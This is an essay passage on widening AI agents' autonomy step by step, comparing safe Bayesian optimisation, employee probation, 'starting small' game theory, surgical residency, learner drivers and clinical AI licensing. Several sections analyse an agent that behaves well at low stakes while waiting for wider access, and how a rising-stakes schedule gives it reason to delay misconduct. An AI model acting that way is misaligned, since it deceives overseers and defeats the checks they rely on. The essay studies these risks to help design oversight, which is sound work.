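SafeOpt, an algorithm introduced by Sui and colleagues in 2015, searches in small steps for the best settings of a system while trying to avoid unsafe ones. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), it requires a starting set of settings known to be safe, a safety threshold, and a smoothness condition. The condition is that the measured quantity changes by at most $L \times d$ between two settings a distance $d$ apart, where $L$ is a known number called the Lipschitz constant.

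*A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) gives the rule for a quantity that must stay below a limit $h$. A new setting $x'$ counts as safe if some setting $x$ that is already safe satisfies

$$u(x) + L\,d(x,x') \le h,$$

where $u(x)$ is the highest value at $x$ that is consistent with the measurements so far. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that a method of this type stays safe throughout with high probability, if the function really is that smooth.

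The rule works well in the invented model, where the harmful ability scores $0.3 + 0.6a$ at autonomy $a$ and the limit is 0.5. Suppose the shop knows that the score rises by at most 1.2 per unit of autonomy, and its upper estimate is always 0.02 above the true score. At propose-only ($a = 0$) the upper estimate is 0.32, which is 0.18 below the limit, so the shop can raise autonomy by $0.18/1.2 = 0.15$. At 0.15 the upper estimate is 0.41, so the next step is $0.09/1.2 = 0.075$. Autonomy rises from 0 to 0.15, 0.225, 0.2625 and so on towards 0.3, and the score never crosses the limit. The shop doesn't need to test the next level before moving there, because the smoothness condition limits how high the score there could be.

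The rule fails when ability jumps suddenly. Suppose the agent receives release credentials when autonomy reaches 0.2, and the harmful score jumps from 0.42 to 0.9. At 0.15 every measurement looks the same as before, so the rule allows the step to 0.225, where the agent is far over the limit. Steps a tenth as long would only delay the jump. No finite $L$ describes such a jump, and a shop that allowed for one anywhere could never take a step.

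Many autonomy grants are jumps of this kind, because access such as a password is either given or withheld. Even gradual changes can have sudden effects. In AISI's simulated network attack, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so tests at 10 million and 20 million would both have shown no successes. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) describes a simulated purchasing agent that passed a case to a person whenever a threshold required it. Near one value of the threshold, a small change sharply increased the share of cases the agent handled alone, because a few common steps, such as recording an invoice, had come within its limits. The share it completed successfully without help remained much lower.

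*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that some popular versions of SafeOpt leave $L$ out of the safety calculation. These versions still depend on a statistical model of the function, which can be wrong about how smooth the function is. The shop could take small steps where smoothness is plausible, such as in the share of orders or the length of a run, and test new credentials on an isolated copy first.

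### Good behaviour while the stakes are low

An agent might also behave well at every low level of autonomy because misconduct there would gain it nothing. It may never have met a situation in which breaking the rules was useful, or it may be deliberately waiting for one, as some employees do until their probation ends.

Suppose the manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is sound, an 18% chance that it is careless, and a 2% chance that it behaves well only while the stakes are low. A careless agent would have a 5% chance of a clean record in the approval setting, and the other two kinds would certainly have one. After a clean record, the probability that the agent is careless falls to about 1%, and the probability that it behaves well only at low stakes rises slightly, to 2.4%. Further clean months would almost rule out carelessness but leave the second probability at 2.4%,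 because a sound agent and one that behaves well only at low stakes produce the same record in this setting.

Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the general problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to use tests in safe situations to predict how an advanced AI system will behave where misconduct could be catastrophic, because they can't test it there without risking the catastrophe. Each further move to more dangerous situations is also a first try.

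Carlsmith argues that if a system behaves well the first time it could do serious harm, this is still meaningful evidence that the developer's whole approach works. People also trust a close friend not to kill them, even though the friend has never had a good opportunity to do so. Evidence about why a system behaves as it does, for instance from studying its internal processes, could distinguish the two kinds of agent in the example, which a longer record can't do. Such evidence is hard to get with current methods, so for now a ladder protects less well against this failure than against carelessness.

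A level with real but recoverable stakes provides some evidence about how an agent will behave at the next. An agent that would steal 500 from the shop reveals itself when it gets the chance, but one that would steal only a much larger sum passes that level.

### A new model halfway up

The record may also come from a model that the shop no longer uses. Zhao and colleagues treat a new version of a car exactly like a new city, so doubt about whether the new version is at least as safe as the old one adds the same number of miles to the miles required. A forecast based on a run of improving versions wouldn't reflect a bad update until the next failure.

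Bishop and colleagues think bootstrapping can still work for systems that change often, if the maker can convincingly show that each update doesn't reduce safety. For coding agents, Khan and Kumar K S propose rerunning a fixed set of tasks and automatically lowering the agent's level if, for example, a new model pushes one of the measures past its threshold. This is an easy way to support the no-worse assumption for the tasks in the set. But a new model may perform as well as its predecessor on every task in the set and also be able to get round a restriction that the old one couldn't. The reruns would show no decline, so they wouldn't reveal this dangerous new ability.

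Replacing the model and widening its autonomy at the same time is worse than doing either alone. If the manager is 90% confident that the new model is no worse than the old one, and 90% confident that unattended work is no worse than supervised work, their confidence in both may be as low as 80%. At that level of doubt, Zhao and colleagues' second city needed more new evidence than the first city had needed from scratch. The shop should therefore wait until the new model has its own record before widening its autonomy.

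## Probation, supervised practice and licensing among people

Employers, hospitals and licensing bodies faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A school can't see how well someone teaches until it gives them a class, and a surgeon learns to operate alone partly by doing so.

Some institutions mainly reveal ability a person already has. Probation, for example, lets an employer watch new workers for a while and keep the good ones. Other institutions, such as apprenticeships and medical residencies, mainly build ability by giving learners harder work as they improve.

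### What a year of teaching reveals

Staiger and Rockoff (2010), in *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information*, argue that schools can tell very little about how effective teachers will be before hiring them. Their best evidence comes from Los Angeles. In 1996, California began paying schools to keep their youngest classes to 20 pupils, and the district, which had been hiring 1,200 to 1,400 elementary teachers a year, hired 3,335 in 1997. The share of new hires without teaching credentials rose from 59% to 72%. If the district had been good at picking the best applicants, hiring so many more teachers should have lowered their average quality. But pupils taught by the 1997 hires later made as much progress as pupils taught by earlier hires.

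A year in the classroom reveals more, though not precisely. Researchers estimate a teacher's effect from how much pupils' test scores improve, allowing for their earlier scores. In Los Angeles and New York, the correlation between the results of one teacher's different classes was between 0.28 and 0.50. Staiger and Rockoff assume a reliability of 0.4, which means that 40% of the variation in a year's results reflects lasting differences between teachers. The rest is noise, such as a disruptive pupil or a dog barking on the day of the test. If a teacher's first class gains 10 points more than average, the best forecast for later classes is therefore only 4 points more. With more years of results, the reliability rises to

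$$\frac{0.4n}{1+0.4(n-1)}$$

after $n$ years, or 57% after two years and 73% after four.

The forecasts also remain accurate when teachers get different pupils. In a Los Angeles experiment that assigned pairs of teachers to classes at random, a one-point difference in the teachers' earlier estimates went with a one-point difference in their pupils' later results. One likely reason is that new teachers already do the whole job, so their work hardly changes when probation ends. Only about 5% of recently hired teachers reported a lighter workload in their first year.

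In Staiger and Rockoff's simulation, a school that has such information and must decide after one year gets the best results by dismissing about 80% of its new teachers. Keeping a weak teacher can harm pupils for decades, while replacing one means a year or two of less experienced teaching. The optimal share stays above 70% even if the reliability is only 0.2.

They also varied when the school could decide. The table shows the average gain in pupils' yearly progress, in standard deviations of test scores.

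| Deadline for the decision | School may dismiss at the end of any year up to the deadline | School must wait for the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Year 2 | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| Year 3 | 0.099 | 0.068 |
| Year 4 | 0.101 | 0.061 |

A longer trial period for teachers helps if the school can end it early. Otherwise it hurts, because the school has to keep its worst teachers for longer.

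These are simulations of a policy that no district in the study followed, and they measure teaching only by test scores. A milder version has some experimental support. In *Information and Employee Evaluation*, Rockoff, Staiger and colleagues gave randomly chosen school principals estimates of their teachers' performance. Teachers with low estimates were then more likely to leave, and test scores rose slightly.

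The case for trying out a candidate when little is known beforehand also applies to AI agents, but the 80% figure doesn't. That figure depends on a large pool of very different applicants, and the online shop has only a handful of models to choose from.

The shop can also learn much more before hiring an agent, because it can test the agent on old faults every night. If each result were as noisy as one year of data on a teacher, 50 independent results would have a combined reliability of 97%. Repeating the same faults would give a lower reliability, because it averages out chance variation in the agent's attempts but not in the shop's choice of faults.

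A trial of one copy of a model is also informative about every other copy, which saves a lot of testing, but the copies are also likely to fail in the same way. If one new teacher in twenty is unsuitable but still passes probation, a city that hires 1,000 teachers will have about 50 unsuitable ones, spread over many schools. If 1,000 shops adopt the same agent in the same configuration, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that it is unsuitable but still passes its trial, either all of the shops will have an unsuitable agent or none will. The average is 50 in both cases, but a city can cope with 50 unsuitable teachers more easily than an industry can cope with 1,000 shops failing in the same way.

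Staiger and Rockoff suggest that schools could first try out teachers on a summer course or a small group of pupils, but they admit that nobody knows how well this would predict performance with a full workload. Similarly, if the shop's agent has worked only under review, the shop doesn't know how well that work predicts the agent's performance without review.

### Good conduct that ends with probation

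Workers also have a reason to behave unusually well while they are on trial. Riphahn (1999), in *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods*, describes economic theory's prediction that people on probation will imitate good workers. Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, tested this prediction at a large Italian bank, which could dismiss new employees at will for their first 12 weeks. After that, Italian law made dismissal very difficult.

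*Absenteeism and employment protection* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2004) summarises a study that followed 858 new employees through their first year and counted the days each one missed because of illness. The employees missed 0.68% of their working time during probation and 1.50% afterwards. The difference stayed about the same after adjustments for the season, the employee, the branch and any steady trend over time. Because the study compares the same people during and after probation, differences between careful and careless employees can't explain the increase.

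The rate more than doubled, but from a very low level. Over a full year, the increase would be from about 1.8 days (0.68%) to about 3.9 (1.50%). Ichino and Riphahn don't conclude that the extra absence was bad for society, because some employees may have come to work ill during probation, which could have spread infections or made them sicker later. Still, a manager who used the first 12 weeks to forecast absence would have predicted less than half the later rate.

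In their model, a worker who takes more time off enjoys the leisure but runs a higher risk of dismissal. The worker chooses the amount of absence $a$ at which the two balance:

$$1 = (1-p)\,C'(a)\,(V_E - V_U).$$

The 1 on the left is the benefit of a little more time off. On the right, $p$ is the strength of legal protection from 0 to 1, $C'(a)$ is how fast the risk of dismissal rises with absence, and $V_E - V_U$ is how much worse off the worker would be without the job. With full protection ($p = 1$), the right side is zero and the threat of dismissal no longer deters absence.

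For an AI agent, $V_E - V_U$ may be zero from the start, because the agent may not care whether it keeps its job. Its conduct on trial would then be free of the distortion found at the bank, and in that respect its record would be a better guide than a person's. But the shop would also be unable to control the agent with the threat of dismissal, which works on most employees. If the agent has goals that wider access would serve, it has as much reason as the bank's employees to behave well until it gets that access.

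The shop does have one advantage over the bank, because it never has to give its agent tenure. It can withdraw the agent's access in the tenth year as easily as in the first week, provided it has kept another way to get the work done.

### Starting small

Employers often start new workers on minor tasks, hoping that an untrustworthy one will cheat while little is at stake. *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), by the economist Joel Watson, examines when this succeeds, using a model of two partners who are unsure of each other and jointly decide how much to put at stake. If they start small and let the stakes grow, trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first.

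*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) gives a version in which only the employer is unsure about the other side. Each month, the employer chooses the stakes $\alpha$, from 0 to 1. If the worker is honest, both gain $\alpha$ and the relationship continues. If the worker cheats, the worker gains $\alpha x$, the employer loses an amount proportional to $\alpha$, and the relationship ends. Only the worker knows $x$, which measures how tempting it is to cheat.

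Let a gain next month be worth $\delta$ times as much to the worker as the same gain now. Honest work at full stakes forever is then worth $1/(1-\delta)$, or about 10.5 if $\delta$ is 0.905. If $x$ is below 10.5, the worker will stay honest at full stakes. If $x$ is higher, the worker will eventually cheat, and the employer wants this to happen while little is at stake.

The worker compares cheating now, which brings $\alpha x$, with one more month of honesty followed by cheating at the new stakes $\alpha'$, which brings $\alpha + \delta\alpha' x$. Waiting is better if

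$$\frac{\alpha'}{\alpha} > \frac{x-1}{\delta x}.$$

The employer must therefore raise the stakes slowly enough that waiting doesn't pay. The table applies the formula to three untrustworthy workers.

| Temptation $x$ | Worker waits if stakes grow faster than | Time from a tenth of full stakes to full stakes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.8% a month | About 3 years |
| 15 | 3.1% a month | About 6 years |
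| 11 | 0.5% a month | About 41 years |

If the employer raises the stakes by 5% a month, the worker with a temptation of 30 cheats at once, when little is at stake. The worker with a temptation of 15 stays honest until the stakes stop rising and then cheats at full stakes. So starting small removes the most tempted workers first. It doesn't remove those who are only slightly too tempted, unless the employer is willing to wait decades, and they do just as much damage when they finally cheat. In Hua and Watson's solution, too, the stakes grow more slowly over time because the workers who remain are harder to expose.

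People seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. Hua and Watson cite laboratory experiments in which players who could choose the stakes started small, and gradual increases in the stakes were associated with more cooperation.

An AI agent may not fit the model's assumption that honest work is rewarding in itself. An agent that gains nothing from honest work will wait to misbehave whenever the stakes grow faster than $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is its discount factor. If it also doesn't mind waiting, $\delta$ is 1, and any planned increase in the stakes gives it enough reason to behave well for now. Starting small would then not expose the agent until it reached the top level.

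Frequent replacement could help. If the shop has a 10% chance each month of switching to another model, $\delta$ is at most 0.9, and the agent waits only if the stakes grow by more than 11% a month. This works only if the agent expects to be replaced and doesn't count on its successor to finish what it planned.

### Graded responsibility in surgery

Hospitals use graded responsibility to build skill. The Dutch researcher Olle ten Cate introduced an approach in which medical schools and hospitals divide clinical work into "entrustable professional activities", such as admitting a patient or repairing a hernia. For each activity, supervisors decide how far to trust a trainee. At first the trainee may only watch, then act with a supervisor in the room, then with one nearby, then alone, and finally supervise others. A trainee can be at a different level for each activity, as an AI agent can on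 a trust ladder with separate levels for each skill.

In deciding how much autonomy to give a trainee, a supervisor is partly predicting how the trainee will do with less help and partly teaching, because trainees develop some skills only when they make the decisions themselves. A trainee may therefore harm patients during training if supervised too little, or after graduating if given too little autonomy.

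In *Readiness of US general surgery residents for independent practice* (George, Bohnen and Williams, 2017), senior surgeons in 14 US programmes rated 536 residents (surgeons in training). They used a five-level scale for how ready the resident was to operate independently and a four-level scale for how much guidance they had given. The study found that not all residents were ready to perform core operations alone by the end of training, and that residents had had limited opportunities for autonomy. According to a review by the American College of Surgeons, the researchers suspected that the two findings were linked.

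Autonomy plausibly makes surgical residents more skilled, but this is hard to prove. Senior surgeons give more freedom to residents who seem ready, so autonomy and skill would be correlated even if autonomy taught residents nothing. *Surgical resident experience with common bile duct exploration* reports that senior surgeons rated 59% of residents who had an earlier assessment on this operation as ready for practice, compared with 18% of those who had none. They also gave the first group more autonomy. Those residents may have improved through practice, or they may have been given more of the operations because they were already better.

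Variation between hospitals offers a way to separate the effect of autonomy on skill from the effect of skill on autonomy. *SIMPL data, complex procedures* studied final-year residents performing advanced operations on the stomach and oesophagus. They had a 45% to 51% chance of operating with meaningful autonomy, depending on the type of surgery. About a third of the variation in autonomy was associated with the training programme, while the complexity of the case made no difference, so local custom seems to matter a good deal. If residents from programmes that grant more autonomy became better surgeons, that would be evidence that autonomy builds skill, though programmes also differ in whom they admit and how they teach.

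Countries also differ in how much autonomy surgical trainees get. *Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training* reports that British trainees in their final year did 56.5% of their groin hernia repairs unsupervised. At one American hospital, about 40% of the teaching surgeons thought trainees couldn't do this operation independently at any stage of training. The British study suggests that Britain's longer training may explain the difference.

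Counting operations alone is a poor way to decide who is ready. *Relationship of procedural numbers with meaningful procedural autonomy* (2018) tried to find how many operations a resident needs before working with little help. For four of the procedures, the target numbers were uncertain or higher than many residents would reach in training. For keyhole gallbladder removal, the number was 52. The paper advises against judging readiness by such counts, which is also a reason to be wary of promoting an AI agent after a fixed number of completed tasks.

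The educational argument for autonomy applies to an AI agent only if the agent learns. A hospital accepts some risk in letting a resident operate because the resident may go on to treat patients for 30 years. If the shop's agent keeps no useful notes and its developer doesn't train on its work, it will be no better after a thousand unattended repairs than before the first. The shop can still justify granting autonomy by the value of the repairs or of the evidence they provide.

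If the developer does train on the records, one shop's experience could improve every copy of the next version, whereas a surgeon's experience mostly stays with the surgeon. The shop would bear the risk of bad repairs while thousands of other shops shared the benefit. Teaching hospitals have a similar problem when their graduates leave, and many countries help pay for medical training partly for this reason.

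### Learner drivers

Driving gives a more direct test of whether supervised performance predicts unsupervised performance, because most teenagers drive first with a parent beside them and then alone. Pnina Gershon and colleagues put cameras and motion sensors in the cars of 90 American teenagers and 131 experienced adults to record crashes, near-crashes and risky manoeuvres.

While the teenagers were learners, they had about as many crashes and near-crashes as the adults. NEJM Journal Watch reports that this rate rose eightfold once they began driving independently, and their rate of risky driving rose fourfold. An examiner who relied on the supervised record and assumed they would drive no worse alone would have underestimated their later rate of crashes and near-crashes by a factor of eight.

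Part of the reason, according to Gershon (quoted by Rapaport), is that parents help teenagers stay focused and avoid dangerous situations. Gershon adds that newly licensed teenagers drive more safely even when a parent is only a passenger, so being watched seems to change how they drive. NICHD's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* (2018), a release from the US institute that ran the study, quotes Gershon as saying there are "some skills that teenagers cannot learn until they are on their own". The supervised driving record therefore reflected how the teenager and parent did together, and it left out skills the teenager had never needed.

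Supervised driving still gives some information about which teenagers are most at risk. *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers' Crash Risk* compared how teenagers drove as learners with 49 later crashes. Those who had made more risky manoeuvres as learners tended to crash sooner once they drove independently. But those who had made more driving errors as learners had a lower risk of crashing. About six and a half more errors went with less than half the risk. These teenagers may have practised in harder conditions, or had parents who let them make mistakes and learn from them. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few crashes, but it is a reason not to treat a low error count under supervision as a sign of safety.

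Many places have responded with graduated licensing, which lets new drivers drive alone after the learner period but restricts, for example, driving late at night or carrying friends. *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of research on the learner period, reports that these systems reduce crashes. It also argues that practice with a parent teaches teenagers to handle a car and pass the test, but that new drivers crash mostly because of distraction, poor judgement and lack of self-control. A restricted period of driving alone gives them experience of dealing with these problems in easier conditions.

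The shop could copy this design by letting its agent work alone on display faults in quiet hours before it works alone on payments during a sale. The shop shouldn't copy a rule that lifts the limits after a fixed number of months. A new driver's risk is highest in the first three months and falls with experience, so a fixed period gives some protection. An agent that doesn't learn will fail as often in its twelfth month as in its first, so the shop should lift the limits only on evidence from work the agent did alone.

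A supervisor's contribution is easier to measure with an agent than with a teenager, because two copies of the agent can work on the same fault, one with a programmer's help and one without. Researchers can't send the same teenager down the same road at the same moment both with and without a parent. The shop can also record every command the agent runs, including mistakes that happened to do no harm, whereas Gershon's team had to fit special equipment to see near-crashes.

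### Licensing clinical AI

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes treating clinical AI somewhat like a human clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Language models can help with a much wider range of diagnoses and treatments. A bill before Congress in 2025 would have let AI systems prescribe medicines without human approval.

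CHLPI's *FDA Approval for AI Isn't Working. What About Medical Licenses Instead?* outlines the proposed steps:

1. The developer applies for a licence for the base model.
2. The licensing authority sets the model's scope of practice, meaning the kinds of work it may do.
3. The model must reach a minimum level of performance in each of those areas.
4. It goes through a period of supervised practice in an accredited clinic or hospital.
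5. After licensing, the authority continues to monitor it, for example by regular retesting.

If a licensed model performs badly, the authority could require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence. It would keep a public database of disciplined models. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, legal responsibility would depend on the model's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for a model with a restricted licence or a high-risk function. Developers would be liable for a model that works more autonomously, for instance on low-risk tasks.

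Making developers liable for a model's autonomous work makes up for some of what the model lacks as a candidate on probation. The model may not care about losing its licence, but its developer will, and the developer can change the model. Liability also gives developers a reason not to ask for more autonomy than the model can handle.

Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter endorse the idea, especially for systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without supervision. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, would regulate sophisticated AI as a care provider instead of a device. It includes provisional licences, compulsory insurance and a patient's right to human review. Utah's prescription pilot already resembles supervised practice under a restricted licence.

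Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), all physicians and medical journal editors, are more cautious. Their editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls the proposal a "clever thought experiment" that might let oversight adapt as models become more complex. They raise two practical problems: someone has to define who is responsible when a model causes harm, and regulators need enough expertise to judge the models. The liability rules only partly settle who is responsible, because a developer, a hospital and the company that connected the model to patient records may each have contributed to one bad prescription.

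Licensing the base model also fits poorly with the evidence on AI capability, because a model's performance depends on its configuration. A doctor who moves to another hospital keeps the same training and judgement, but a model may be configured differently there, so supervised practice in one hospital may be weak evidence of how it will perform in the next. The authority could license the whole deployment configuration instead, but it would then have many more licences to review.

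Frequent new versions also make it difficult to license AI systems this way. If supervised practice takes a year and the developer releases a new model every four months, the licensed version will be three releases old when it qualifies. Disciplinary measures can create the same problem. A doctor is still the same person after a remedial course, but a patched model is a new version, and the patch may have changed more than the fault it was meant to fix.

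Revoking an AI model's licence would also have a much larger effect than revoking a person's. A suspended doctor's patients can usually see a colleague, whereas every copy of a suspended model must stop on the same day. That protects patients quickly if the model is dangerous, but hospitals that depend on it would lose it all at once, and a regulator who knows this may hesitate to suspend it.
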